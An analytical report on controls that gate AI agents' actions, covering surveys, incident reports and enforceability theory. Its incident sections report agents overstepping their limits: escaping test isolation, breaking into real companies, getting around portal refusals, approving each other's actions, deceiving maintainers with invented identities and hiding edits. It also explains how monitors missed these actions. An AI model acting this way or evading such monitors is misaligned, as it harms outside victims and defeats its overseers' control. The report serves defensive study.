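EMA's sample of 202 is small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the 65%. Some respondents were only evaluating agents, so some of the out-of-scope actions may have happened in trials.

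A sponsor's interest influences which questions get asked and which results become headlines. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends permissions for agents that are "continuously enforced at runtime", and IBM sells identity products. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of that report, points out that the findings favour what IBM sells. AWS advises companies to set security limits outside the agent, where its own gateway sits. The advice may well be right, since the argument for external checks doesn't depend on these surveys, but agreement among the sponsors adds little support.

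### Written policies

In the daily transfer cap example, a company may have put the cap in its written policy. It may also log every transfer its agents make, have a gate that refuses any transfer over the cap, or have lost money to a transfer that got through. Any of these can be true without the others, but vendors tend to describe them all as one "governance gap".

According to Emerging Europe, 32% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 sample had a finished policy for governing AI, 33% were still developing one and 35% had none. IBM's best-known governance figure, the 68% that "lacked AI governance", is the sum of the last two groups. In 2025, 37% had a finished policy, 22% were developing one and 41% had none. IBM studies different organisations each year, so the fall from 37% to 32% doesn't mean that any company dropped its policy. IBM also reported in 2025 that 87% of organisations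 had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with 37% having a policy.

A finished policy may also go unenforced. In 2025, 45% of the organisations with a policy had a strict approval process for AI deployments, or about 17% of the whole sample. Even that process approves an agent only once, before it starts work, and doesn't cover its later tool calls.

A gate can apply a limit to each agent separately only if each agent has a unique identity. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents required unique identities for agents and enforced the requirement, while 32.2% required them without consistently enforcing it. So more than a third of the companies with this rule did not reliably apply it. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, describes the general problem as a gap "between what's written down and what's enforced".

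A review policy can weaken a company's control over its AI systems. Some organisations AWS interviewed still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it, and the company ends up with AI systems that its security staff don't know about.

### Seeing what agents do

The 21% may leave out most companies with nearly complete visibility, because an executive who can follow every agent but one should still answer no. EMA asked about more specific abilities, and the results were less bleak. About 47% of its respondents said they lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. That leaves about half who say they can reconstruct what an agent did.

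Companies may overstate how well they can see their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security research, ran a survey for Token Security, which sells identity security for agents. In the resulting report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), most enterprises claim strong visibility into their agents. Yet in a press release that probably covers the same survey, the Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments. Both results could be accurate if respondents considered only the agents they knew about when they answered the question about visibility.

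EMA found the same overconfidence about permissions. While 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61% trusted their agents' permissions without limiting them in this way. EMA also found that companies had paused or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of those agents still had working credentials. Such an agent can be missing from a company's inventory and still be able to reach a production system.

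Visibility helps a company investigate and write better rules, but it does not stop an irreversible action.

### Blocking an action

EMA's survey comes closest to counting the companies that put gates on their agents' actions. It found that 69 of 202 respondents (34.2%) evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. The others rely on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

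That probably understates how many companies can block some agent actions, because standing permissions also enforce limits at runtime, regardless of the amount, the recipient or what the agent did earlier. But the 34.2% may include companies that check only which tool an agent is using, not the size of a transfer.

The Cloud Security Alliance reported on what organisations do when an agent exceeds its scope:

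- 38% require human approval for the action;
- 24% require a log entry;
- 11% block the action automatically.

If the approval comes before the action takes effect, about half of these organisations have a gate, but most of those rely on a person to operate it. Few have chosen automatic refusal. One reason may be that a false block interrupts work immediately and draws complaints, while a missed violation may never be discovered.

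Many companies respond too slowly to make up for a missing gate. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. A response within minutes may stop an agent that is slowly copying a database, but it comes too late for a single payment or email. Even the faster group therefore fails the "act" test for irreversible actions.

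Agents increasingly connect to outside tools and data through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Cequence Security reports that 14% of organisations let agents connect this way without restriction. Most of the rest keep a list of approved connections and block others by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but only 49% of those with a list have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. Approved tools can change, so a list gradually becomes less reliable if nobody revisits it.

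Microsoft's 47% does not belong among these figures. *Cyber Pulse* quotes it in a passage about agents that attackers turn against their owners, but it comes from a chapter of Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026) on employees who put company data into AI tools, often through personal accounts. The top priorities for these controls were preventing uploads of sensitive data (42%), training employees (38%), detecting risky users (37%) and identifying sensitive data that goes into or comes out of AI tools (37%). A company could do all of this and still have nothing to stop an agent from making a forbidden transfer. The survey is also more than a year old, from July and August 2025, and the figure had risen from 39% the year before.

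### Having suffered harm

More than half of the organisations in EMA's 65% reported a near miss rather than actual harm. TechInformed breaks the figure down into 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who reported a near miss, caught before it had any material impact. In a sample of 202, that is about 59 and 72 organisations respectively. The near misses could as easily be evidence that existing controls work, though some may have been luck.

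EMA's 65% figure also combines two different failures, since it covers agents that went outside their "intended scope or authorized access". An agent that renews a software contract nobody asked it to renew, as in OpenAI's example, exceeds its intended scope but uses only the access it was given. An agent that finds and uses someone else's password exceeds its authorised access. A fixed rule can stop the use of the password but perhaps not the renewal. The figure does not show how common each failure is, although this matters a great deal for which type of gate a company should buy.

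Other surveys of roughly the same thing gave higher figures. In the AIUC-1 briefing, 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour, including unauthorised system access and improper data exposure. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions, so up to 92% had seen it happen or did not know. Nearly half of organisations had experienced a security incident involving an agent, according to the survey report, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Differences in wording could easily produce a range from 65% to 92%, since "risky behaviour" covers more than "measurable impact" and respondents may use "never" sparingly. In both the Zenity and EMA surveys, overstepping was far more common than an incident or a measurable impact.

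Some of the larger figures for harm have little to do with agents. The AIUC-1 briefing cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. "AI failures" could cover anything from a faulty forecast to a chatbot that gives bad advice. IBM's studies count data breaches, defined as events that put confidential records at risk, so their data may omit costly mistakes such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

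### The denominator behind IBM's 97%

It is easy to read IBM's 97% as meaning that nearly all companies lack access controls on their AI systems. The 2025 report covers 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind. Of these, 13% reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach:

0.13 × 600 = 78 organisations

The 97% applies only to this group:

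0.97 × 78 ≈ 76 organisations

The headline percentage describes about 76 organisations, or just under 13% of the sample. Only about two organisations with an AI-related breach had proper controls. IBM published no matching figure that year for the other 522 organisations in the sample. Another 8%, or 48 organisations, did not know whether their breach had involved an AI security incident. IBM's press release, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), includes the caveat that organisations with an AI-related breach made up a small part of the sample.

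Most of these incidents could have happened without an agent. The most common type, at 30%, was a supply-chain compromise, such as a tampered plug-in. Prompt injection, the attack most closely associated with agents, accounted for 17%, or about 13 organisations. Emerging Europe notes that the missing controls, which IBM calls "AI access controls", include role-based access and multifactor authentication, which mainly determine who may use an AI system. They do not gate an agent's actions, so they would not stop an authorised user's agent from emailing a confidential file.

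IBM warns that margins of error cannot be applied to its results because the researchers selected organisations by judgement and not at random. They also did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. If so, controls may be rarer among breached organisations in general than its figures suggest.

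The 2026 edition allows a comparison between companies that had an AI incident and the whole sample, which was missing before. Emerging Europe reports that 21% of organisations, or about 126 of 602, had an incident on an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data, so 60% did not. This 60% is a much better estimate than 97% of how many companies lack access controls on AI, although it too covers only companies that had suffered a breach.

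### Whether controls reduce incidents

A buyer would most like to know whether companies with gates have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and contributed to the AIUC-1 work, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term study has compared incident rates between organisations that follow technically specific security frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He considers the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". He was talking about frameworks, which combine many controls. The effect of a gate alone would be even harder to measure, because companies that install gates usually change other things at the same time.

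Koyejo's admission carries some weight because it goes against his interests as a co-founder of Virtue AI, whose chief executive calls for a central check on every tool call. He does expect specific controls to work, by analogy with multifactor authentication, which he says reduced breaches where high-level commitments did not. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, draws a similar lesson from cloud security, where short-lived credentials and least privilege limited how far intruders could move. Both analogies are reasonable grounds for optimism about narrow permissions, but neither is based on measurements of agents.

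IBM's 2026 figures allow a crude comparison. Suppose that the 92% and the 40% refer to the same kind of control. The approximate numbers of organisations would then be:

| | AI-related breach | No reported AI-related breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| No access controls on AI | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, about 4% of the organisations with access controls had an AI-related breach, against 32% of those without. There are several reasons to doubt that the controls caused this eightfold difference. The 92% refers to *proper* controls and the 40% to any controls, so an organisation with weak controls could count as lacking them in one figure and having them in the other, which would exaggerate the gap. Respondents also described their controls after the breach, and people who have investigated a break-in through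 an AI system are likely to conclude that its controls were not proper ones. Companies with good access controls probably have better security in other respects too. Finally, every organisation in the table had suffered some kind of breach, so the figures leave out companies whose controls prevented all breaches.

Companies that make little use of AI create a bias in the opposite direction. They have no reason to put access controls on it and little chance of an AI-related breach, so they fall into the second row and lower the 32%. The published figures don't show how these errors balance out, so the table is at best a reason to run a proper study.

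Surveys about agents' misbehaviour have a further problem, because a company can only report what it has noticed. Suppose agents break a rule at 50 of 100 companies with good logs and at 50 of 100 without them. If every affected company with logs notices, but only one in five of the others does, the survey will record 50 violations in the first group and 10 in the second, making the better-controlled companies look five times worse. A gate adds to this effect because it records every attempt it refuses, and respondents may well count these as near misses. The third or so of EMA's respondents who reported no *known* out-of-scope action could include both the safest companies and the least observant ones.

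Outside testing doesn't depend on what companies notice or admit. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment in which independent researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on their attack surface, blast radius and defences. Nearly all had the combination of features that could let an attacker take them over with a single hostile document. These scores are stronger evidence than a manager's confidence, but they rate products rather than the companies using them, which can add strict controls to a weak product or switch off the protections in a strong one.

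## Incident reports: which control was missing or failed

A survey can count the companies whose agents overstepped, but it rarely records where in the system the action got through. Detailed incident reports often do. At the point of enforcement, a harmful action can have one of four histories:

- no gate stood in its path;
- the policy did not cover it;
- a judge or a human approver allowed it;
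- a gate stopped it.

One incident can include several of these, since an agent that works for a day may attempt thousands of actions. Some reports don't establish what happened, and in those cases the right answer to which control was missing or failed is "not known".

### Ordinary work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In the third, an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative in a way the user had not intended.

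It is not known which control was in place in each incident. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, but users can turn these requests off, and Anthropic finds that they accept 93% of them. Somebody may have approved the deletion without reading the request closely, or Claude Code may never have asked. The migrations are described only as "attempted", so a gate may have stopped them or they may have failed for some other reason. People did catch some actions of this kind. Anthropic built a test set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, but it does not say how many were refused and how many were flagged.

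Different controls would have helped in each case. If the agent's credentials had not given it access to the live database, the migrations would have been impossible, whatever it proposed. The branch deletion is harder to prevent with a rule. In a version of the case that Anthropic adapted for publication, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could forbid deleting shared branches altogether, but it would also block people who do want to delete them. No rule can determine what this user meant, and the unrequested renewal in OpenAI's example presents the same difficulty.

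An agent can also act on something that belongs to someone else. In another of Anthropic's adapted cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the agent could not undo it. Which control was missing or failed is again not known, although the system that held the list evidently accepted the change. ASD lists poorly enforced boundaries as one cause of unsafe agent behaviour, and advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

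### No gate in the action's path

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while laboratories were testing how well models can attack computer systems. In a typical test, the model gets a fictional target and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off the commercial product's safeguards to measure everything the model can do, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main control.

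In the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that isolation did not exist. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, both believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the prompts told the models so, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Three Claude models then broke into three real organisations:

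- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

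Nobody was monitoring these runs in real time. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents in one exercise open internet access so that they could download tools, but nothing checked what they did there. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The sandbox kept agents away from AISI's own systems, and none tried to break out. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. AISI shut down every run within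 an hour of the alert.

OpenAI had working isolation, but its agents broke through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July that involved several models, chiefly an unreleased research model. The agents' sandboxes had no internet access but could reach one shared internal service. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The boundary was not tamper-proof by Anderson's standard, and there was no second check behind it.

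OpenAI's products have several further layers of protection, including models that review an agent's actions and classifiers that screen for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had not used them in these tests, nor had it run the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could make a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundred times less frequent in the same kind of test. Some of that improvement probably comes from the prompt, which can influence what the model does but can't block an action.

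The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion, which was too late for the alert to work as runtime enforcement.

### Actions that the policy left open

A gate can refuse only what its policy forbids, and two of these testers had not written down the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden data. AISI had not told its agents to use the internet only for downloads, or not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. A gate that enforced the instructions the testers did give would have let the attacks through.

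Anthropic's prompts also included "You have no internet access", a statement of fact that doesn't prohibit access if it turns out to be false. In later guidance, published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A gate still has to enforce the same boundary.

Impossible tasks contributed to the failures. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been answered correctly by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the attack. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An agent that rarely gives up and cannot succeed by permitted means will keep proposing other means, so a fallible judge has more chances to miss one. This is only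 part of the explanation, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

### Judges and approvers

The product safeguards were off during these incidents, so the incidents cannot show how a model-based judge performs in live use. As a substitute, Anthropic ran its judges on the records of its three incidents in September. One was the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which rules on proposed actions before they run. Another was an offline monitor, which reads records afterwards, so it can raise an alarm but cannot prevent an action.

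| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | No share given; the alarm depended on the model describing the harm itself |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the first two incidents but would not reliably have stopped the third. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the judge was instructed not to block. If so, at least part of the fault lies in the policy rather than the judgement.

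A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes, which is how the offline monitor failed on Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this led the monitor to treat its actions as causing no real harm. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

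Anthropic's classifiers against cyber misuse would have blocked all three incidents, but they reacted to the opening instructions of the exercise, before the model had done anything. They would have ended a properly isolated test just as quickly.

OpenAI ran a similar check and reports that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to improve its monitors on these kinds of behaviour, so the result may overstate what they would have caught in July.

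Human oversight also failed. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules by exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not understand the significance of this. Their staff closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed testing. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day staff finished the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The people who could have stopped the tests approved continuing them without the facts they needed. Any human approver who sees one request at a time runs the same risk.

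The agents accepted approvals from one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that its instructions covered the exercise target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents that read the board declined to take part, so the models' training had some effect, but not reliably. A gate that required every call to carry a record of the person who delegated it, as Brockway recommends, could have blocked the call because no person had delegated it.

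### Refusals

On 18 June, during research into public spending on medicines, an OpenAI agent requested data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of the requests, but the agent got around the refusals and opened both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

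The portal checked requests at the resource itself and correctly refused the agent's, but it was an old system and failed to enforce its refusals. It is not known whether OpenAI had its own control on the agent's requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was in an internal evaluation, that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, and that it told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The government's systems had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that investigators will examine why.

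Earlier software would usually have reported an error at the first refusal. An agent may try something else, so a gate must handle every later attempt correctly too. Repeated refusals are also evidence that something is wrong, so Claude Code's auto mode hands the session to a person after three in a row.

In AISI's most serious case, human review was the control that worked. The agent could propose a change to the open-source project, but a maintainer had to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended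 on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

PyPI's automatic security systems also worked, but too late to count as a gate. They removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but it had already run on the 15 systems.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also redesigned its networks so that a break-in at one service would not by itself give an agent access to the internet.

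OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor the tests in which the attack began. Its monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

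OpenAI's system examines whole sequences, as Kaptein and colleagues asked for, but it raises alerts rather than blocking actions before they happen. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response within an hour is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that lasts for days, as the one in July did.

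Anthropic chose to block such actions with a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. While putting such measures in place, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and, briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Outside testers must now keep the internet off by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. In Anthropic's own checks, the new monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the earlier incidents, as expected, since they were built in response to those incidents.

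Anthropic also thinks it made a mistake in Mythos 5's final training. It left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now believes the omission probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a simulation of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke such actions, so the absolute rates mean little, but the difference suggests that a gate would have fewer harmful proposals to block from the newer models.

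AISI is adding detailed network controls to its exercises, along with monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It will require testers to justify internet access each time. In Australia, the minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

### From cases to frequencies

One incident proves that a failure is possible, and a good report also shows where it occurred. It is harder to estimate how often the failure will happen. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but AISI counted attempts, Anthropic counted runs that got into a real system, and the tasks and models also differed. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often a company's invoicing agent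 would fail.

AISI's runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind on GitHub, so one bad run may have led to others. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this gap may not be entirely due to differences between the models.

First accounts can also be wrong. Anthropic's July review missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm.

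Companies largely control what outsiders learn. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not confirm another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters had published the story. At OpenAI's request, the outside review of the Hugging Face attack by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported in August. That period excluded the warning signs of May and June.

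Incident reports rarely show a gate working, because when a gate refuses a forbidden transfer, it logs the refusal and nobody writes a report. A hundred published failures could come from a gate that stops half of all forbidden actions or from one that stops 99.99% of them. To tell which, someone would also have to count the refusals and check how many were false blocks.

The laboratory cases also occurred under unusual conditions. In the cyber tests, the models had instructions to attack, their normal safeguards were off, some tasks were impossible, and testers ran the exercises up to thousands of times. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Medicare case is a partial exception because the agent's task was ordinary research, although it too happened during an evaluation.

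Companies deploying agents would normally keep the safeguards on, which should make such attacks rarer. But their agents often hold credentials for live systems, so they can do damage without escaping any containment. For example, the agent that deleted the shared branches had only misunderstood a request.

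## Theory: which policies a gate can enforce

An incident report can show that no gate checked an action, but not whether any gate could have enforced the policy the action broke. Some policies cannot be enforced by any gate, however well it is built. Computer scientists have studied this limit since 2000, and their results apply to AI agents because the results don't depend on how the monitored program chooses its actions.

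### Violations that show at a definite moment

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping the program when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Any run that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation.

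One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message. The assistant's daily transfer cap is also a safety property, because the violation is complete as soon as a transfer takes the total past the cap.

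By contrast, if a rule says a seller must deliver any service a customer has paid for, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The seller has not definitely broken the rule at any point, because delivery might still come.

Adding a deadline turns this rule into a safety property, because a violation can now be detected when the time runs out. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can refuse the logins even though it cannot prevent the failure. If the rule is instead that the system must answer every request within three minutes,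 the passage of time causes the violation, and the monitor can only record it. The assistant's revocation rule is enforceable for the same reason as the login rule. The gate can only observe the user's decision to revoke access, but it can block the emails that would break the rule.

A monitor can also miss information leaks, because it observes only the run that happens, while a leak lies in the difference between possible runs. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential file about a merger, then accepts a lunch invitation if the merger is going ahead and declines it if not. Either reply looks innocent, but the choice between them reveals what the file says. Schneider pointed out that this is why information flow is not a property of single runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the point to agents, whose guardrails are monitors of the same kind. Even Fides, a defence that tracks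 sensitive data through an agent's plan, does not prevent leaks through the agent's choice of what to do next, as its developers acknowledge.

A company can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property than it needs, such as "no sending after reading", but this will also block some harmless actions.

A gate must also be able to observe the violation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes this a second condition for gates that can only allow or block, and leaves the builder to prove that a particular gate meets it. In the paper's model, the gate receives facts such as an action's target but not the contents of a message. The model also doesn't cover timing, so an agent could leak a secret through the length of its pauses.

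### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed edit automata, which can also suppress an action and insert it later. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything that takes effect obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a program that already obeys the policy runs exactly as it would without the monitor.

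An edit automaton can enforce the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the program makes a payment, the automaton holds it back but lets the program continue as if it had gone through. If a confirmation arrives, the automaton releases both. If none ever arrives, the payment is never sent, so the policy isn't broken. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes final only once the group is complete.

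This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far complies with the policy, and the automaton can release its held actions at those points. The method fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and payments overlap. If the agent makes a second payment before confirming the first, then a third before confirming the second, and so on without end, at least one payment is always unconfirmed. The automaton then never reaches a point at which it can release everything, unless it may reorder the actions. Ligatti and colleagues show this for programs that open and close shared resources. Overlapping payments follow the same pattern, and they would be routine in a busy accounts department.

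A monitor also cannot simulate every action. For example, it cannot simulate sending an email and wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is really sent.

### Deciding before an irreversible action

Ray analyses a gate that has to decide on each action at once and can't take an allowed action back. The gate works from the actions that have already taken effect, the action now proposed, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient is on the approved list. For the first theorem, Ray assumes that these answers are always right. Such a gate can then enforce, soundly and transparently, exactly those safety policies that its memory can represent. (The theorem leaves out the degenerate policy that no run could ever satisfy.)

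"Memory" has a precise meaning here. The gate can be in one of a fixed number of states, it can store a fixed number of values, such as the name of the logged-in user, and it can keep counters for each recipient or other key. For the transfer cap, the key combines the recipient with the date. With a cap of 1,000, a short series of proposals would go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
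|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, supplier A, 600 | 0 | 600 | Allow | 600 |
| Monday, supplier B, 500 | 0 | 500 | Allow | 500 |
| Monday, supplier A, 500 | 600 | 1,100 | Block | 600 |
| Monday, supplier A, 400 | 600 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| Tuesday, supplier A, 500 | 0 | 500 | Allow | 500 |

The gate is sound because no counter can pass 1,000, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent because it blocks only transfers that would themselves break the cap.

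Ray also proves that a transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. The example of a payment that must later be confirmed shows why. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate must allow it, because a compliant run could begin with this payment and continue with a confirmation. If the agent then never confirms, the money has gone and the gate has allowed a violation. If the gate blocks the payment instead, it has interfered with a run that might have been compliant. The result still holds if the gate may rewrite actions or decide partly at random.

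Because the theorem rules out enforcing the original policy on the original payment tool, however good the model or the gate, a company would probably change the policy or the tool. It could require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property and easy to check. Or it could have the tool reserve the money first and transfer it only on confirmation, so the gate can hold the payment while it is still reversible.

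### The path as an input

Where Ray asks what a gate can guarantee, Kaptein and colleagues offer a common form for writing its policies. Each policy is a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. *P* is the path, the steps the agent has completed so far with their inputs and outputs. *s\** is the action the agent now proposes, and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have read which categories of data. The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

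Ordinary access control fits this form. It checks whether the agent's list of permissions includes the type of action proposed, and returns 0 if it does and 1 if not. It doesn't use the path, the details of the action or the organisational state. An agent with permission to send email gets a 0 for every email, whatever it has read beforehand. A rule against leaks would also use the path. In one of the sample policies, every data source has a sensitivity level, and the score for an external email is the highest level the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is level 3 on a scale of 5, the score would be 0.6.

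For the sample policies, the gate can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it at each step. The summary can include details such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether anybody has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Ray's counters work the same way. According to Kaptein and colleagues, three of the eight sample policies don't need the path at all and can run once, before the task starts. One of these limits agents to permitted working hours. A single check seems insufficient for that policy, because a task that starts five minutes before closing time may run well past it.

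The weakest part of the framework is its claim that the output is a probability. The 0.6 above measures how sensitive the file is, and nobody has shown that 60% of such emails are violations. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their product treats the scores as indications of severity, and they call calibration the central open problem.

Their rule for combining policies adds to the difficulty. It takes the chance that an action violates at least one policy to be

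1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

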